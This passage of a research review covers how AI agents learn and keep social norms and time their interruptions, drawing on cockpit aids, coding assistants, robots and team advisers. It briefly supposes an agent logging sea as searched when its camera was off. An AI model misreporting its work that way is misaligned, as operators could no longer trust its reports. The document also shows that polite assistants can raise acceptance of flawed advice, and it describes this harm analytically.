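Some of the false norms were only redundant, such as two versions of the same rule with different limits. Others came from coincidence. The newcomer had never seen anyone move when the river was more than 55% polluted, so it concluded that moving was forbidden then. But the river never got that dirty, because agents kept cleaning it. An agent on the coast could similarly conclude that nobody may call a pilot before dawn, when nobody calls because the unit doesn't fly before dawn.

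The newcomer also missed a real norm because the norm was hard to follow. Farmers were supposed to give the cleaners apples for their work, but had to chase them around the map to do it and often failed. After 300 steps, the newcomer gave this norm only a 40% chance of existing. A human newcomer who saw a farmer with apples chasing a cleaner would probably have inferred the norm.

In 2025, Scheutz and Little took a much more cautious approach in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent watches demonstrations by people or agents who follow the norms. If every demonstrator does the same thing in a given state, the agent treats that action as obligatory. If demonstrators differ, it treats each of their actions as permitted. It treats all other actions as forbidden unless it has evidence to the contrary. It then practises the task using only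 actions it has seen.

Scheutz and Little give the example of a simulated supermarket. Two shoppers take different routes from the entrance to the baskets, so both routes are permitted. The agent then looks for points where their paths meet again and for what changes there. Neither shopper had a basket before one such point, and both had one after it, so the agent infers that a shopper must get a basket at some stage. It infers in the same way that a shopper must then pay. They report that the agent learned the task faster than ordinary trial-and-error methods and committed no violations.

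This suits a supervised system, because an agent that does only what it has seen people do will rarely shock its operator. But it can mistake a habit for a duty. If every pilot turns left at the headland because the wind usually comes from the west, the agent will treat turning left as a rule. Scheutz and Little acknowledge this problem. Their guarantee against violations also assumes that every action has exactly the effect the agent predicts, which is not true of an aircraft in a gale. In a situation that no demonstrator met, the agent has no examples to follow and would have to stop and ask, quite possibly during an emergency.

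### Is it a norm or just her preference?

Most of these methods reduce what people do or say to some kind of score. Malle and colleagues object that, without further distinctions, a reward signal mixes what one person likes with what a community expects, and good intentions with good outcomes.

The coast agent's first estimate has this problem. Suppose the agent works with three operators and records how many of its offers each one accepts.

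| Operator | Accepted in level flight | Accepted while aiming |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Second | 0 of 4 | 0 of 3 |
| Third | 4 of 4 | 0 of 3 |

An agent that has a record of only the first operator will annoy the second by offering him help in level flight, although it will correctly keep quiet while he aims. With records of all three operators, it can infer that whether someone accepts help in level flight depends on the person, but that everyone refuses it while aiming.

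Even then, the agent has found only a possible norm, because three people may each dislike interruptions without expecting anything of one another. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* lists four kinds of evidence that could help: explicit instructions, regular patterns of behaviour, the benefits and drawbacks of that behaviour, and approval or disapproval. On the coast, a sign in the briefing room would be an instruction. A pilot who waits to report although he wants to go home is acting against his own wishes, which suggests that he feels obliged to wait. The clearest evidence would be the first operator telling off a colleague for calling the third while he was aiming. The call wouldn't have disturbed her, so she would have no personal reason to object.

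Praise is much less informative than criticism. People rarely thank anyone for doing what everybody is supposed to do, and operators won't praise an agent for staying silent when it should. An agent that learns from rewards will therefore get feedback on its mistakes but very little on the norms it follows correctly.

The penalty also doesn't depend on the agent's intentions. One agent might offer help at a sensible moment, a second before an emergency call that nobody could have predicted. Another might offer help during an emergency call. Both lose 3 points, although a human supervisor would forgive the first agent and complain about the second.

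This perhaps matters little as long as one operator works alone with one agent, because she gets what she wants either way. It matters more when somebody else takes over or when she asks the agent to explain itself, and most when she likes something that her unit forbids. For example, if she enjoys chatting during emergency calls and rewards the agent for it, the agent will learn to chat and will be unable to tell from its score that her colleagues would object.

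The objection doesn't apply to all learning from behaviour. Oldenburg and Tan gave each agent its own desires and a separate set of shared norms, and a newcomer inferred a norm when others acted against their own interests. In 2019, *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* said no algorithm could use this kind of evidence about what agents give up to follow a norm. The newcomer also inferred many false norms, so a person would still have to check what such an agent had learned.

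Malle and colleagues would also put the task itself on the same scale as the norms, which in this version runs from −1 to +1 instead of from 0 to 1. "Be efficient" might be a mild requirement of 0.3. The agent would choose the plan with the lowest total penalty for violations. It would earn nothing for compliance, since otherwise it could collect unlimited points for avoiding prohibited acts such as collisions. Saving two minutes of fuel could then never justify an interruption that the unit strongly forbids. However, someone has to supply all the weights, and people are more used to ranking things by importance than to giving them numbers.

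### Recognising the situation

An agent can follow a norm such as "don't call a pilot who is aiming" only if it can tell whether she is aiming. *SONAR* (Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad, 2024) describes a robot control system that separates interpreting the situation from applying norms to it. The system first turns readings from cameras and microphones into facts, such as the distance to a person. A set of rules then interprets these facts socially, for example by treating a conversation at a short distance as personal. Other rules determine what the robot must or mustn't do, such as greet a person it hasn't greeted yet. A last set adjusts how the robot acts, for instance by lowering its voice.

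The categories are deliberately vague. The system uses *fuzzy logic*, in which a distance of two metres can be "low" to a degree of 0.8 and "medium" to a degree of 0.2, and it can adjust these boundaries as it observes people. In simulations, the robot started with rules that people had written, such as "speak quietly at work", and learned only what the words in them meant, such as what counts as quiet in a particular society. It managed this even when it misread a fifth of the situations.

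Twenty-five adults also tried the system, without the learning part, on a small humanoid robot. It succeeded in 77% of the tasks, but its accuracy was only 63% when false alarms counted as errors. In one task, the robot was supposed to treat a participant as its captain when the participant put on a captain's hat. It did so every time, but it also raised 11 false alarms because it sometimes became deferential on seeing the hat lying on the table. An aircraft agent that checked only whether the camera screen was on could make the same kind of mistake.

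Participants rated this robot's behaviour as more appropriate with the social rules than without them. Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad say in their abstract that people also trusted the robot more with the rules, but their questionnaire showed no significant difference in trust. The robot also started more conversations when it had the rules, so participants may have rated it higher partly because it was livelier.

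Language models can work from written norms without anyone translating each one into code. *MINDS* (Sahu, Som and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called Norm-RAG, which looks up relevant passages in a document about norms before it judges a conversation. The system first divides the document into passages that each cover one topic. A language model then describes each passage, and the latest remark in the conversation, by the speaker's aim, the relationship between the speakers, the wording and the circumstances. The system retrieves the passages that best match the remark. The model then names the norm that applies, judges whether the speaker kept it, and writes a note to use with the next remark.

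Sahu and colleagues tested Norm-RAG on 31 conversations in which one person spoke English and the other Mandarin or Spanish. They measured the percentage of correct answers before and after adding Norm-RAG.

| Model | Naming the norm | Judging whether the speaker kept it |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 (8B) | 57.4 → 64.4 | 45.4 → 54.4 |
| Qwen-3 (32B) | 62.3 → 67.9 | 57.1 → 60.2 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 67.8 → 69.1 | 61.6 → 60.2 |
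| GPT-4o-mini → GPT-4o | 64.6 → 70.4 | 57.2 → 63.6 |

The last row has the best results, but it compares two different models, and the weaker one saw only the latest remark. The other rows are fairer comparisons because the same model saw the whole conversation both times. Written norms helped the two weaker models most and barely helped Phi-4. Only about 12% of the labels in the conversations mark a violation, so these percentages are a poor measure of how often a model would notice one.

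These models are now old, and the best current ones would probably do considerably better. The test also covers norms for apologies, requests and criticism between people, not the norms of a control room. Still, using a language model fills a gap in written policies like those Bradshaw's group proposed, because nobody has to define "busy" in advance. The model can read the rule, the radio transcript and the state of the operator's console, and make a reasonable guess about whether she is busy.

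The agent needs to be surer of its guess when a mistake would do more harm. In the worked example, the operator accepts 80% of offers in level flight and 25% while aiming. With the original penalties, the agent should offer help if it is more than 64% sure that she is in level flight. If the penalty for an unwanted offer while she is aiming is 12 points instead of 3, because she may lose sight of the boat, the agent needs to be about 90% sure.

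## Does good etiquette improve the operator's work?

An agent that stays silent until it is 90% sure the moment is right will sometimes withhold help the operator needs. Waiting is justified only if badly timed messages do real harm to her work. Christopher Miller encountered this problem in the 1990s while working on an automated assistant for helicopter pilots, who found that early versions offered far more help than they needed. The pilots spent nearly a third of their time telling each other what they intended to do, so the designers added a simple interface through which the assistant could show its intentions and take instructions. Crews seem to have performed better afterwards, and their acceptance of the assistant rose more than their performance did.

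That project didn't isolate etiquette as the cause. Miller and Raja Parasuraman, a psychologist who studied how people use automation, tried to do so in an experiment they published in 2004.

### An impatient aid in a simulated cockpit

Sixteen people, some of them pilots, steered a simulated aircraft with a joystick and managed its fuel while diagnosing engine faults. An automated aid with no face, voice or name monitored the engine and sent them text messages about which readings to check. For example, a message might warn that the engine's pressure ratio was close to the yellow zone and recommend checking the exhaust temperature too, in case the engine had flamed out.

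Parasuraman and Miller varied the aid's reliability (its advice was correct for either 6 or 8 faults in 10) and its etiquette, which they defined by timing. The patient version gave five seconds' warning before a message. It sent nothing if the person was already making the check it would have recommended, and it waited for them to finish one check before recommending another. The impatient version sent messages without warning, told people to do things they were already doing, and urged them on to the next check too early.

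People diagnosed more faults correctly when the aid was more reliable, and also when it was more patient, whatever its reliability. They did almost as well with the patient aid that was right 60% of the time as with the impatient aid that was right 80% of the time. Their trust ratings followed the same pattern. In interviews, one participant hated how the impatient aid kept interrupting during a diagnosis, and another liked that the patient aid appeared only when it was useful.

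To test whether any interruption would have done the same harm, Parasuraman and Miller tested four more people with an aid that sent only general reminders, such as not to forget the engine while flying the aircraft. Some reminders arrived without warning at busy moments and others didn't. This difference had no significant effect on diagnosis or trust, although reliability still affected both. Parasuraman and Miller concluded that the impatient aid had done harm by nagging people about work they were already doing.

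Four people can't establish that, because a group that small would reveal only a very large effect. The messages also differed in more than rudeness. Someone can ignore a general reminder, but they have to read an instruction about a particular gauge and compare it with what they are doing. The extra reading may have caused the harm, even if no one felt insulted. The experiment also detected no difference between the patient 60% aid and the impatient 80% one, but sixteen people are too few to show that the patient aid was as good.

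### Trust without reliability

If patience can make up for poor advice, a designer might spend the budget on manners instead of reliability. Parasuraman and Miller anticipated this worry and pointed out that people did best when the aid was both patient and reliable. That is a good reason to keep improving reliability, but it doesn't address the effect on trust. People trusted the patient 60% aid more than the impatient one, though both gave wrong advice about 4 faults in 10.

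A patient aid gives the operator time to check its advice properly, but it may also make her less inclined to check. Suppose an aid gives wrong advice on 40 of every 100 faults (all figures here are invented). With an impatient aid, the operator checks 80% of the advice but is so rushed that she spots only half of the errors in what she checks, so she catches 16 of the 40. With a patient aid, she has time to spot 90% of the errors in what she checks. If she checks 60% of its advice, she catches about 22. If she comes to trust it so much that she checks only 40%, she catches about 14, fewer than with the impatient aid.

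Diagnosis improved overall in the simulator, so having more time presumably outweighed any loss of vigilance. But Parasuraman and Miller didn't report separately how often people followed wrong advice, and their experiment was too short to show how much trust would grow over months.

A recent experiment counted acceptance of good and bad advice separately. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people make everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock, with a language-model assistant. The assistant first asked half of them two questions about their preferences, which most people would consider good manners. Everyone received one sound recommendation and two that each broke a stated requirement, for example by allowing two weeks for an installation that had to happen within one.

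| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reading a recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Sound recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Flawed recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

The questions made people more willing to accept both sound and flawed recommendations. The gap between the two acceptance rates barely changed, from 22 percentage points to 24, so people became no better at telling them apart. Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, because the assistant used people's answers to make recommendations that suited them better. But asking about part of a decision also seemed to make people less careful about that part. They accepted 60% of flawed recommendations when the flaw was in something the assistant had asked about, compared with 43% when it was in something else.

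People who answered the questions were more satisfied, but they did not rate their general trust any higher. In *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026), however, people rated a responsive robot about 26 points higher than a less responsive one on one 100-point trust scale, though they did the task no more accurately. The responsive robot may also have had richer conversations with them, which could explain part of the difference in trust.

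### A grounded ship and too many alarms

Parasuraman and Miller also interpreted two real cases as failures of etiquette. In one, the *Royal Majesty* ran aground on a shoal near Nantucket in June 1995 with 1,509 people on board, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. A damaged antenna cable had cut off the satellite signal. The navigation system then estimated the ship's position from its speed and heading, without correcting for wind and tide. In their reading, the officers took the system's silence to mean that all was well, because a human navigator would surely have spoken up after losing the signal.

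*Safety Recommendation* (1997), from the US National Transportation Safety Board, partly supports this reading. The satellite receiver sounded an alarm for only one second, in a chart room behind the bridge. The installer had never connected the receiver to a louder external alarm. The main console's display switched from satellite positions to estimated ones without any visible change.

But the NTSB gave several causes, including the cruise line's poor training, the design of the equipment, and the second officer's failure to act on several signs that the ship was off course. It also thought the accident might have been avoided if the autopilot had compared the satellite position with that of the ship's other, radio-based receiver and sounded an alarm when they disagreed. Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal, Part II* objects that even the official account concentrated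 on automation and neglected basic seamanship. Nobody had reset the depth alarm from 0 to 3 metres when the ship left Bermuda, so it did not sound as the ship crossed the shoals.

In the other case, pilots thought early collision alarms in airliners went off too often and began to disregard them, although they had been trained to expect false alarms and investigate them. Parasuraman and Miller compare the system to a junior crew member who keeps raising false alarms and wasting the captain's time. A simpler explanation is that if only one alarm in twenty signals a real danger, a busy pilot has reason to discount the next one, regardless of its etiquette.

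The ship's equipment gave too little warning and the aircraft's gave too much, and the idea of etiquette can explain both in hindsight. These explanations can suggest what to test, but they can't show that better manners would have changed what the crews did, because nobody repeated the voyage with an alarm that the officers could hear. Inaudible and unreliable alarms are also familiar engineering faults, which an engineer could fix without a theory of etiquette.

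### Rude feedback that raised scores

In a master's thesis at Clemson University, *The Impact of Automation Etiquette on User Performance and Trust*, Guyton (2021) set out to extend the cockpit result to a much larger group and found almost the reverse. Guyton recruited 208 students to play an online game at home and analysed data from 204 of them. Half played taxi dispatchers, who had ten seconds to pick the closest taxi and customer on a map. The rest played battlefield commanders, who matched friendly and enemy units in an otherwise identical game.

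An automated aid listed the possible pairs, either unsorted or ranked from best to worst, and its calculations were right 60% or 80% of the time. After each answer, the student saw a line of feedback. The polite version praised correct answers in green and apologised for bad news. The rude version showed only "correct answer" for correct answers and used red text to blame students for mistakes ("you are wrong, you cost the company the fare").

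Dispatchers who got rude feedback matched 68.9% of pairs correctly, compared with 64.3% for those who got polite feedback. Commanders showed no such difference. Across both games, accuracy was slightly higher with rude feedback when the aid ranked the pairs (73.5% against 71.0%), but not when it left them unsorted.

Students in the rude group said they relied on the ranked list more, rating their reliance 60 out of 100 on average, compared with 53 in the other group. They were also less confident that they could manage without the aid (63 against 67) and found the work harder. Their overall trust in the aid was about the same.

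Richard Pak, who supervised the thesis, and his laboratory published a version of it in 2024 as *The role of automation etiquette and task-criticality on performance*. They report the improvement in the condition with the most capable aid, which ranked the pairs and was right 80% of the time, and attribute it to greater reliance on the aid. This makes sense because a student who always took the top pair in that condition would have scored about 80%. With an aid that was right 60% of the time, the same habit would have lowered the score to about 60%. Rude feedback in the game, like patience in the cockpit, changed how people regarded the aid but did not improve its advice.

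The evidence that rudeness helps is weak. Etiquette explained only about 1% of the variation in accuracy. Guyton's tests also seem to count each student's four rounds as separate observations, although each student received only one kind of feedback, and this makes small differences look more certain than they are. The study is better evidence that polite feedback brings no *large* benefit, at least in a short game.

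| | Parasuraman and Miller | Guyton |
|---|---|---|
| People | 16, some of them pilots | 204 students |
| Task | Flying, managing fuel and diagnosing faults together | Matching pairs on a map in ten seconds |
| Bad etiquette | Premature or redundant instructions without warning | Curt or blaming feedback, partly in red |
| When messages came | During the diagnosis | After the answer |
| Accuracy with bad etiquette | Lower | Slightly higher or no different |

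Sample size may explain part of the disagreement, since small experiments that find an effect often overestimate it. The timing of the messages probably matters more, because feedback that comes after an answer can't interrupt the thinking behind it. Rude feedback also had some practical advantages in the game. It was quicker to read when the answer was correct, and its red text was hard to miss. Students who received rude feedback rated the task as more important, so blame may have kept them alert.

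Extra pressure can probably help a bored student at home, but a pilot handling three tasks at once may already have too much. Guyton tried to make the students busier by having them respond whenever a certain name appeared on the screen. Most ignored this task, and on average the students caught about 10% of the names, so the study provides little evidence about how rude feedback affects a very busy operator.

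### When should a coding assistant speak up?

Most recent experiments on this question involve programmers, whose editing software records what they were doing when a suggestion arrived. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites research estimating that programmers take 10 to 15 minutes to recover from an interruption when fixing a bug, and 30 to 60 minutes when working on security or the overall design of a program.

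In *Need Help?* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), 65 students wrote code for 20 minutes with an ordinary chat assistant and 20 minutes with one that also made suggestions without being asked. The proactive assistant normally waited for a pause in the student's work and left at least 20 seconds between sets of three suggestions. It responded at once if the student's code produced an error. Some students got a version that could also preview its edits in their code. Others got a persistent version, which waited 5 seconds instead of 20 and showed five suggestions at a time.

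| Proactive version | Increase in tests passed, compared with ordinary chat | Students who preferred it to ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions | 18% | 90% |
| Suggestions with previews | 12% | 80% |
| Persistent suggestions | 12% | 47% |

Students still got more done with the persistent assistant than with ordinary chat, but fewer than half wanted to keep it, and several called it distracting or annoying. Unlike the ordinary assistant, all three proactive versions could see the student's code, which may explain some of the improvement.

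To find out when an assistant should intervene, Pu, Lazaro and colleagues (*Assistance or Disruption?*, 2025) gave 18 computer science students three assistants in turn. One only answered requests. Another also intervened unasked, and a third did the same but showed what it was doing through a visible cursor and status messages. Students needed about 20 seconds to make sense of each contribution from the two proactive assistants, compared with 35 seconds for the one that waited for requests, but they didn't finish the tasks any faster with the proactive ones.

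They also felt more disrupted. Their average disruption rating on a seven-point scale was 1.6 for the assistant that waited, 4.6 for the one that intervened, and 3.8 for the one with the visible cursor. According to the paper's abstract, the cursor and related features reduced disruption, but the difference between 4.6 and 3.8 was not statistically significant.

The proactive assistants intervened 398 times, and students took up 53% of these interventions. They were most likely to do so just after changing several lines (73%), writing a comment (69%) or running the program (67%). Comments were a risky cue, because some students wrote them as notes to themselves and didn't want a response. Pauses were a worse cue, because students who stopped typing were usually thinking hard, whereas the designers had assumed they had attention to spare.

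The 21 engineers who tried the system in *Towards Cognitive Process-Aware Proactive Writing Support* (2026) had similar trouble. It stepped in after 20 seconds of inactivity. They found that it helped them express themselves, but it brought no significant gain on most other measures, and they complained about its timing and their lack of control. On the coast, an operator who hasn't touched her console for 20 seconds may be working out where a drifting boat has gone.

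Professional programmers also seem more receptive to an AI's offers of help at the end of a piece of work. *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2026) studied 15 of them for five days in their normal jobs. The programmers took up 52% of the offers to review code they had just committed (saved as a finished unit). They dismissed 62% of the offers that appeared just after they had rejected an edit by the AI, and one compared these to advertising. But the offers differed in content as well as timing, since those made after a rejection were for more help with something the programmer had just turned down.

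The programmers took about 45 seconds to respond to code when the assistant had started the conversation, and about 101 seconds when they had started it themselves. Kuo and colleagues take the difference as a sign that the suggestions fitted what people were thinking about. They may be right, but people also read faster in the experiment with clarifying questions, where they accepted more mistakes. Only 27% of the programmers rated the assistant's suggestions as reliable, so it isn't clear that their quick responses were good ones.

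An assistant can also learn its timing from the person, as the coast agent does. *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (2025) describes a system that times its code suggestions by how developers react. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* reports that, over two months, the share of suggestions that developers accepted rose from 4.9% to 18.6%, and wasted calls to the model fell by 75%. If a wasted call is one whose suggestion nobody accepts, developers who used to see 1,000 suggestions and accept 49 would now see about 292 and accept 54. They would get roughly as much useful code with about 700 fewer interruptions.

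The two student experiments used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are now old. Current models make better suggestions, so their interruptions are more likely to be worthwhile. But a good suggestion can still interrupt someone who is trying to hold a complicated idea in their head.

### Is it the timing or the wording?

*When2Talk* (2026) provides a fairly clean test of timing for an agent in a car, because its context-sensitive version gave passengers no extra information about the car or its surroundings. That version delayed some messages and dropped others that the situation had made redundant. Passengers felt less interrupted in all five situations where it did this.

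In *Oops, Not Now* (2026), four of the ten people who used a game assistant disliked its habit of commenting unasked, in some cases after every move, but they rarely objected to what it said. Several of them valued the same kind of explanation when they had asked for it.

There is much less evidence that courteous wording helps. Asking "Would you like some help?" is more polite than simply helping, because it lets the person refuse. In *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (2025), about 570 people read descriptions of an AI that helped on request, offered help first, or helped without asking. Those who read about the offer felt roughly as much threat to their self-image (2.9 on average) as those who read about the unrequested help (2.8). The average for help on request was 2.5. These differences are small, and people who imagine an assistant may react differently from people who work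 with one.

Timing therefore seems to account for most of the benefit, and polite phrasing for very little. None of these experiments varied both at once, so this conclusion comes from comparing different people doing different tasks. A direct test would be easy to run. The coast agent could send the same fuel warning at a good or bad moment, worded politely or curtly, and researchers could compare how often operators dealt with it correctly.

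"Timing" is also a slightly misleading word for what helped, because the patient cockpit aid and the agent in the car both suppressed messages that people no longer needed. *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (2026) separates two steps. An event prompts the system to check whether help might be relevant, and a more specific rule then determines whether it gives any. The coast agent could consider sending a message about fuel when a camera run ends, then send nothing if the operator has just opened the fuel display.

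The evidence that good timing makes people more comfortable is much stronger than the evidence that it improves their work. Of the experiments here, only Parasuraman and Miller's found that people worked more accurately when equally reliable advice was well timed, and it had sixteen participants. Chen and colleagues' programming students disliked the persistent assistant, but they passed about as many extra tests with it as with the less persistent version that had previews.

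Comfort is a poor target on its own, because an agent can avoid every complaint about interruptions by never sending a message. The alarm on the *Royal Majesty* was so unobtrusive that nobody noticed it. People who supervise coding agents want some interruptions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports a survey in which 65% of developers wanted an agent to check in before it changed critical or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when its instructions were ambiguous. A designer could let the coast agent learn when to offer help with a search, but keep its warning about a lost position signal as a fixed policy that refusals could not change.

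## Do people work better with robots and team advisers that keep social norms?

People expect a colleague to get more than timing right. On the coast, an agent with perfect timing might still fly so close that the operator has to turn away, take the last slot at the tanker when another crew needs it more, or log a strip of sea as searched when its camera was off. These actions would break norms of personal space, fairness and honesty. Other norms include taking turns on the radio and helping whoever has fallen behind.

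People usually give better ratings to robots that keep social norms, but researchers have rarely checked whether people also work better with them. Researchers recorded team scores in the largest experiments on AI advisers for teams, but so far they haven't shown that having an adviser raises those scores.

### Many ratings, few measures of work

*The Unspoken Rules of Engagement* (Lawrence, 2023), a University of Waterloo thesis, reviewed 69 studies of robots and social norms. Lawrence and colleagues published a version of the review in 2025 as *The Role of Social Norms in Human–Robot Interaction*. People met a robot in some studies and only saw a video or picture of one in others. Eighteen studies dealt with how robots move around people, another 18 with how they communicate, 14 with how close they come to people, and only two with cheating.

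Most of the results favour robots that keep norms, although copying human manners doesn't always work. People were generally more comfortable when a robot approached from the front left or front right than from straight ahead or behind. But people found a robot waiting for a lift less intrusive when it stood in a fixed place outside the queue than when it queued as a person would.

Lawrence doesn't count how many of the studies measured people's performance. The three studies in the review's "performance" category concern norms about how well the *robot* should work. Nearly all the findings Lawrence summarises are about what people preferred or how they rated the robot. In one exception, a robot followed conventions for combining several channels of communication, which made the task faster and reduced mental effort. Lawrence asks researchers to rely less on questionnaires and to observe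 behaviour in direct encounters with robots.

In one of the reviewed studies, for example, a robot asked people to do odd things, such as throw letters in the bin or water a house plant with orange juice. Whether people complied did not depend on how reliable and trustworthy they thought the robot was.

Roesler and colleagues' *Toward understanding the effects of socially aware robot behavior* (2022) is a survey of researchers in the field. Earlier experiments had each tested norms in a specific scenario, so Roesler and colleagues asked how respondents thought norm-following affects people's view of robots in general, and what would make a good benchmark for it. The answers can help in designing experiments, but they are weak evidence about operators, especially as the respondents had presumably read many of the same rating studies.

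### A robot that steals

In Lawrence's own experiment, 62 people with an average age of 24 took turns with a badly behaved robot to find objects hidden in a laboratory. Lawrence told them they would earn two dollars for each object they found, but everyone received the same payment. The robot had wheels and one arm, and hidden experimenters controlled much of what it did, though the participants believed it was acting on its own.

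The robot kept to the rules with half of the participants and broke a norm on each of its last four turns with the others. It rammed two boxes marked "Fragile" to reach an object behind them. It kept searching until halfway through the participant's next turn. It made a loud noise, although everyone had heard that researchers nearby needed quiet. Finally, it moved a red cup from the participant's tray to its own, so the participant lost a point.

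Technical faults spoiled the data of two participants, which left 30 in each group. Their average ratings afterwards were:

| Scale and its range | Robot kept the norms | Robot broke them |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to rely on the robot (5–25) | 14.7 | 12.6 |
| Discomfort (6–30) | 11.6 | 14.8 |
| Enjoyment (9–45) | 37.6 | 35.0 |
| Competence (5–25) | 18.9 | 17.9 |
| Warmth (5–25) | 13.2 | 13.3 |

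The differences in reliance, discomfort and enjoyment were statistically significant. But Lawrence tested six scales (the sixth was a general rating of the experience), and only the discomfort result would survive the usual correction for testing so many. The journal version, Lawrence, Azizi and colleagues' *Examining the Impact of Robot Norm Violations on Participants’ Trust, Discomfort, Behaviour* (2025), reports in its abstract that the violations also lowered the robot's perceived competence, but that difference was not significant in the thesis.

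Participants who met the badly behaved robot also talked more and showed more anger, surprise and amusement. Their skin sensors recorded more frequent signs of arousal during the violations than during quiet reading, while the other group showed no such increase. But only 25 people's sensor data were usable, and a crash or sudden loud noise would make most people jump whether or not it broke a norm.

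A bigger problem is that breaking the norms helped the robot win. The well-behaved robot gave up when boxes blocked its way and never found its last object, so it could score at most three out of five, and the participant usually won. The norm-breaking robot often won by a single object. Its opponents had therefore just lost a game, and believed they had lost two dollars, because of what it did. People might resent that even if no norm forbade it. Lawrence could have separated the effect of norm-breaking from the effect of losing by having the robot break norms in ways that gained it nothing.

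The experiment doesn't show whether people did their own work better or worse, because Lawrence didn't analyse how well they searched. An operator who sees this robot ram a fragile box has learned something true about how it treats obstacles, so she should trust it less.

### A cheat or a malfunction?

In *Socially Intelligent Mission Assistant*, Sanders-Oseguera, Soukhamneut and colleagues compared how people react to cheating by a robot and by a person. At the US Air Force Academy, 75 people played 30 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against either a small humanoid robot or a human, and the opponent either cheated or played fairly. Players then rated their opponent's warmth and competence and their own discomfort, so this experiment also measured people's opinions rather than how well they worked.

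Cheating lowered the robot's average competence rating from 4.05 to 2.99 but did not change the human's. Players also found the robot much less warm than the human and felt less comfortable with it. These results are preliminary, and each of the four groups had fewer than 20 people.

People may think that a robot that cheats is broken, whereas they would think a human who cheats is sly. This would fit a study by Korman and colleagues, which Lawrence describes, in which people who watched videos of a robot littering or pushing into a queue tended to dismiss its actions as unintentional. If operators reason the same way, an operator whose agent enters her search area uninvited will think it is faulty rather than rude, and she may start to doubt its fuel readings as well. That doubt could be useful if the same software handles the agent's movements and its fuel readings, but otherwise it could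 waste her time.

### Advisers for a whole team

An operator on the coast usually belongs to a team, and an agent could try to help the whole team. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funded a four-year programme on this, called Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams (ASIST). According to DARPA's *ASIST*, the programme started from *theory of mind*, people's ability to infer what others are thinking from what they do, and so predict what they will do next. DARPA wanted agents that could watch a team, infer its members' goals and plans, and give advice that suited them.

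In the programme's third study, teams of three searched a collapsed building in the video game Minecraft. A medic diagnosed the victims' injuries, an engineer cleared rubble, and a transporter located victims and could carry them fastest. Each team played two 17-minute missions and scored points for rescues. Six research groups each supplied an AI adviser that sent players text messages. Other teams had a human adviser or no adviser.

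*Effectiveness of Teamwork-Level Interventions* (Pynadath, Gurney and colleagues, 2023) describes the adviser from the University of Southern California (USC), which had no information about victims or rubble. Other programs sent it measures of the team, such as the players' anxiety, their trust in each other, and the number of unanswered requests for help. The adviser used these to estimate five aspects of teamwork, including coordination and motivation, and then calculated which of its messages would be likely to improve them most. The researchers set the strength of each link in the adviser's model by hand, with what they call "significant guesswork".

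One of its messages came close to enforcing a norm. If a player had received at least two requests from a team-mate and answered none, the agent could point this out. Players ignored fewer requests afterwards in 12 of the 18 missions where it did so. In another message, the agent suggested that somebody help a player who had at least five outstanding requests, but the backlog eased in only 2 of 20 missions. Naming the person who isn't answering may work better than appealing to everyone. But the two messages had different triggers, and without similar teams that got no message, we can't tell how much would have changed anyway.

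Teams with the USC agent had the lowest mission scores of any group but the highest ratings for collective effort, above even the teams with a human adviser. Pynadath and colleagues point out that these teams had scored lower on tests of gaming skill before they began, and that their agent sent fewer messages than any other adviser. They were also surprised that, across the whole programme, teams with a human adviser did not do significantly better than teams with no adviser.

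### Did advised teams score higher?

*TRIBE* (Jalal-Kamali, Gurney and colleagues, 2026) analyzes what all 111 teams in the third study said to each other. A program sorted the missions into eight conversation patterns by the topics discussed. The researchers ranked the patterns by average mission score, from 635 points down to 421. The table groups the patterns into three levels and adds the six AI agents together.

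| Adviser | Missions | In the three best patterns | In the middle two | In the three worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 16 (57%) | 7 (25%) | 5 (18%) |
| Human | 26 | 9 (35%) | 9 (35%) | 8 (31%) |
| AI | 168 | 72 (43%) | 34 (20%) | 62 (37%) |

Teams without an adviser did best. Jalal-Kamali and colleagues say this is because the stronger teams happened to end up without an adviser. They cite the conversations as proof, because the program sorted them without seeing any scores.

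That argument doesn't work, because the conversations took place during the missions, when the advisers were already sending messages. If an adviser distracted a good team, the team might start to talk like a weak one, and the program would count it as weak. The gaming tests that the USC teams took beforehand are much better evidence that the groups were uneven, because no adviser could have affected the scores. But they only help to explain that one agent's results.

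The USC agent looks far better when judged by what happened after each message. Teams moved to a higher-ranked pattern after 32.5% of its messages and to a lower-ranked one after 20%. For the human adviser the figures were 30.7% and 25.2%, and with each of the other five AI agents, teams moved down slightly more often than up. However, the USC teams started low, so they had more room to rise, and two of the researchers behind *TRIBE* had helped build the USC agent. The patterns also account for less than a fifth of the variation in scores, so a team could move up the ranking without rescuing any more people.

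ASIST has therefore not shown that advised teams outscore unadvised ones, or that AI advisers are better or worse than human ones. It also hasn't shown that advice is useless, because with 13 or 14 teams in each group, a comparison between two groups would usually miss an improvement smaller than about one standard deviation, which would be a large effect for a few text messages. The AI advisers did change how teams moved between patterns of conversation. Teams with each of the six differed from unadvised teams in this respect, while teams with a human adviser did not differ significantly.

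### Information or encouragement?

Supporting a team-mate can mean telling her something she needs to know or telling her that she is doing well. In *Artificial Social Intelligence in Action*, Williams, Bendell and colleagues (2023) sorted the AI advisers' messages by content and compared the mix each team received with its score in the second mission.

| Type of message | Example | Share of all messages | Correlation with score |
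|---|---|---|---|
| Information | A victim nearby is ready to move | 3% | +0.32 |
| Status update | Three minutes are left | 7% | +0.25 |
| Encouragement | "Great job" | 30% | −0.24 |

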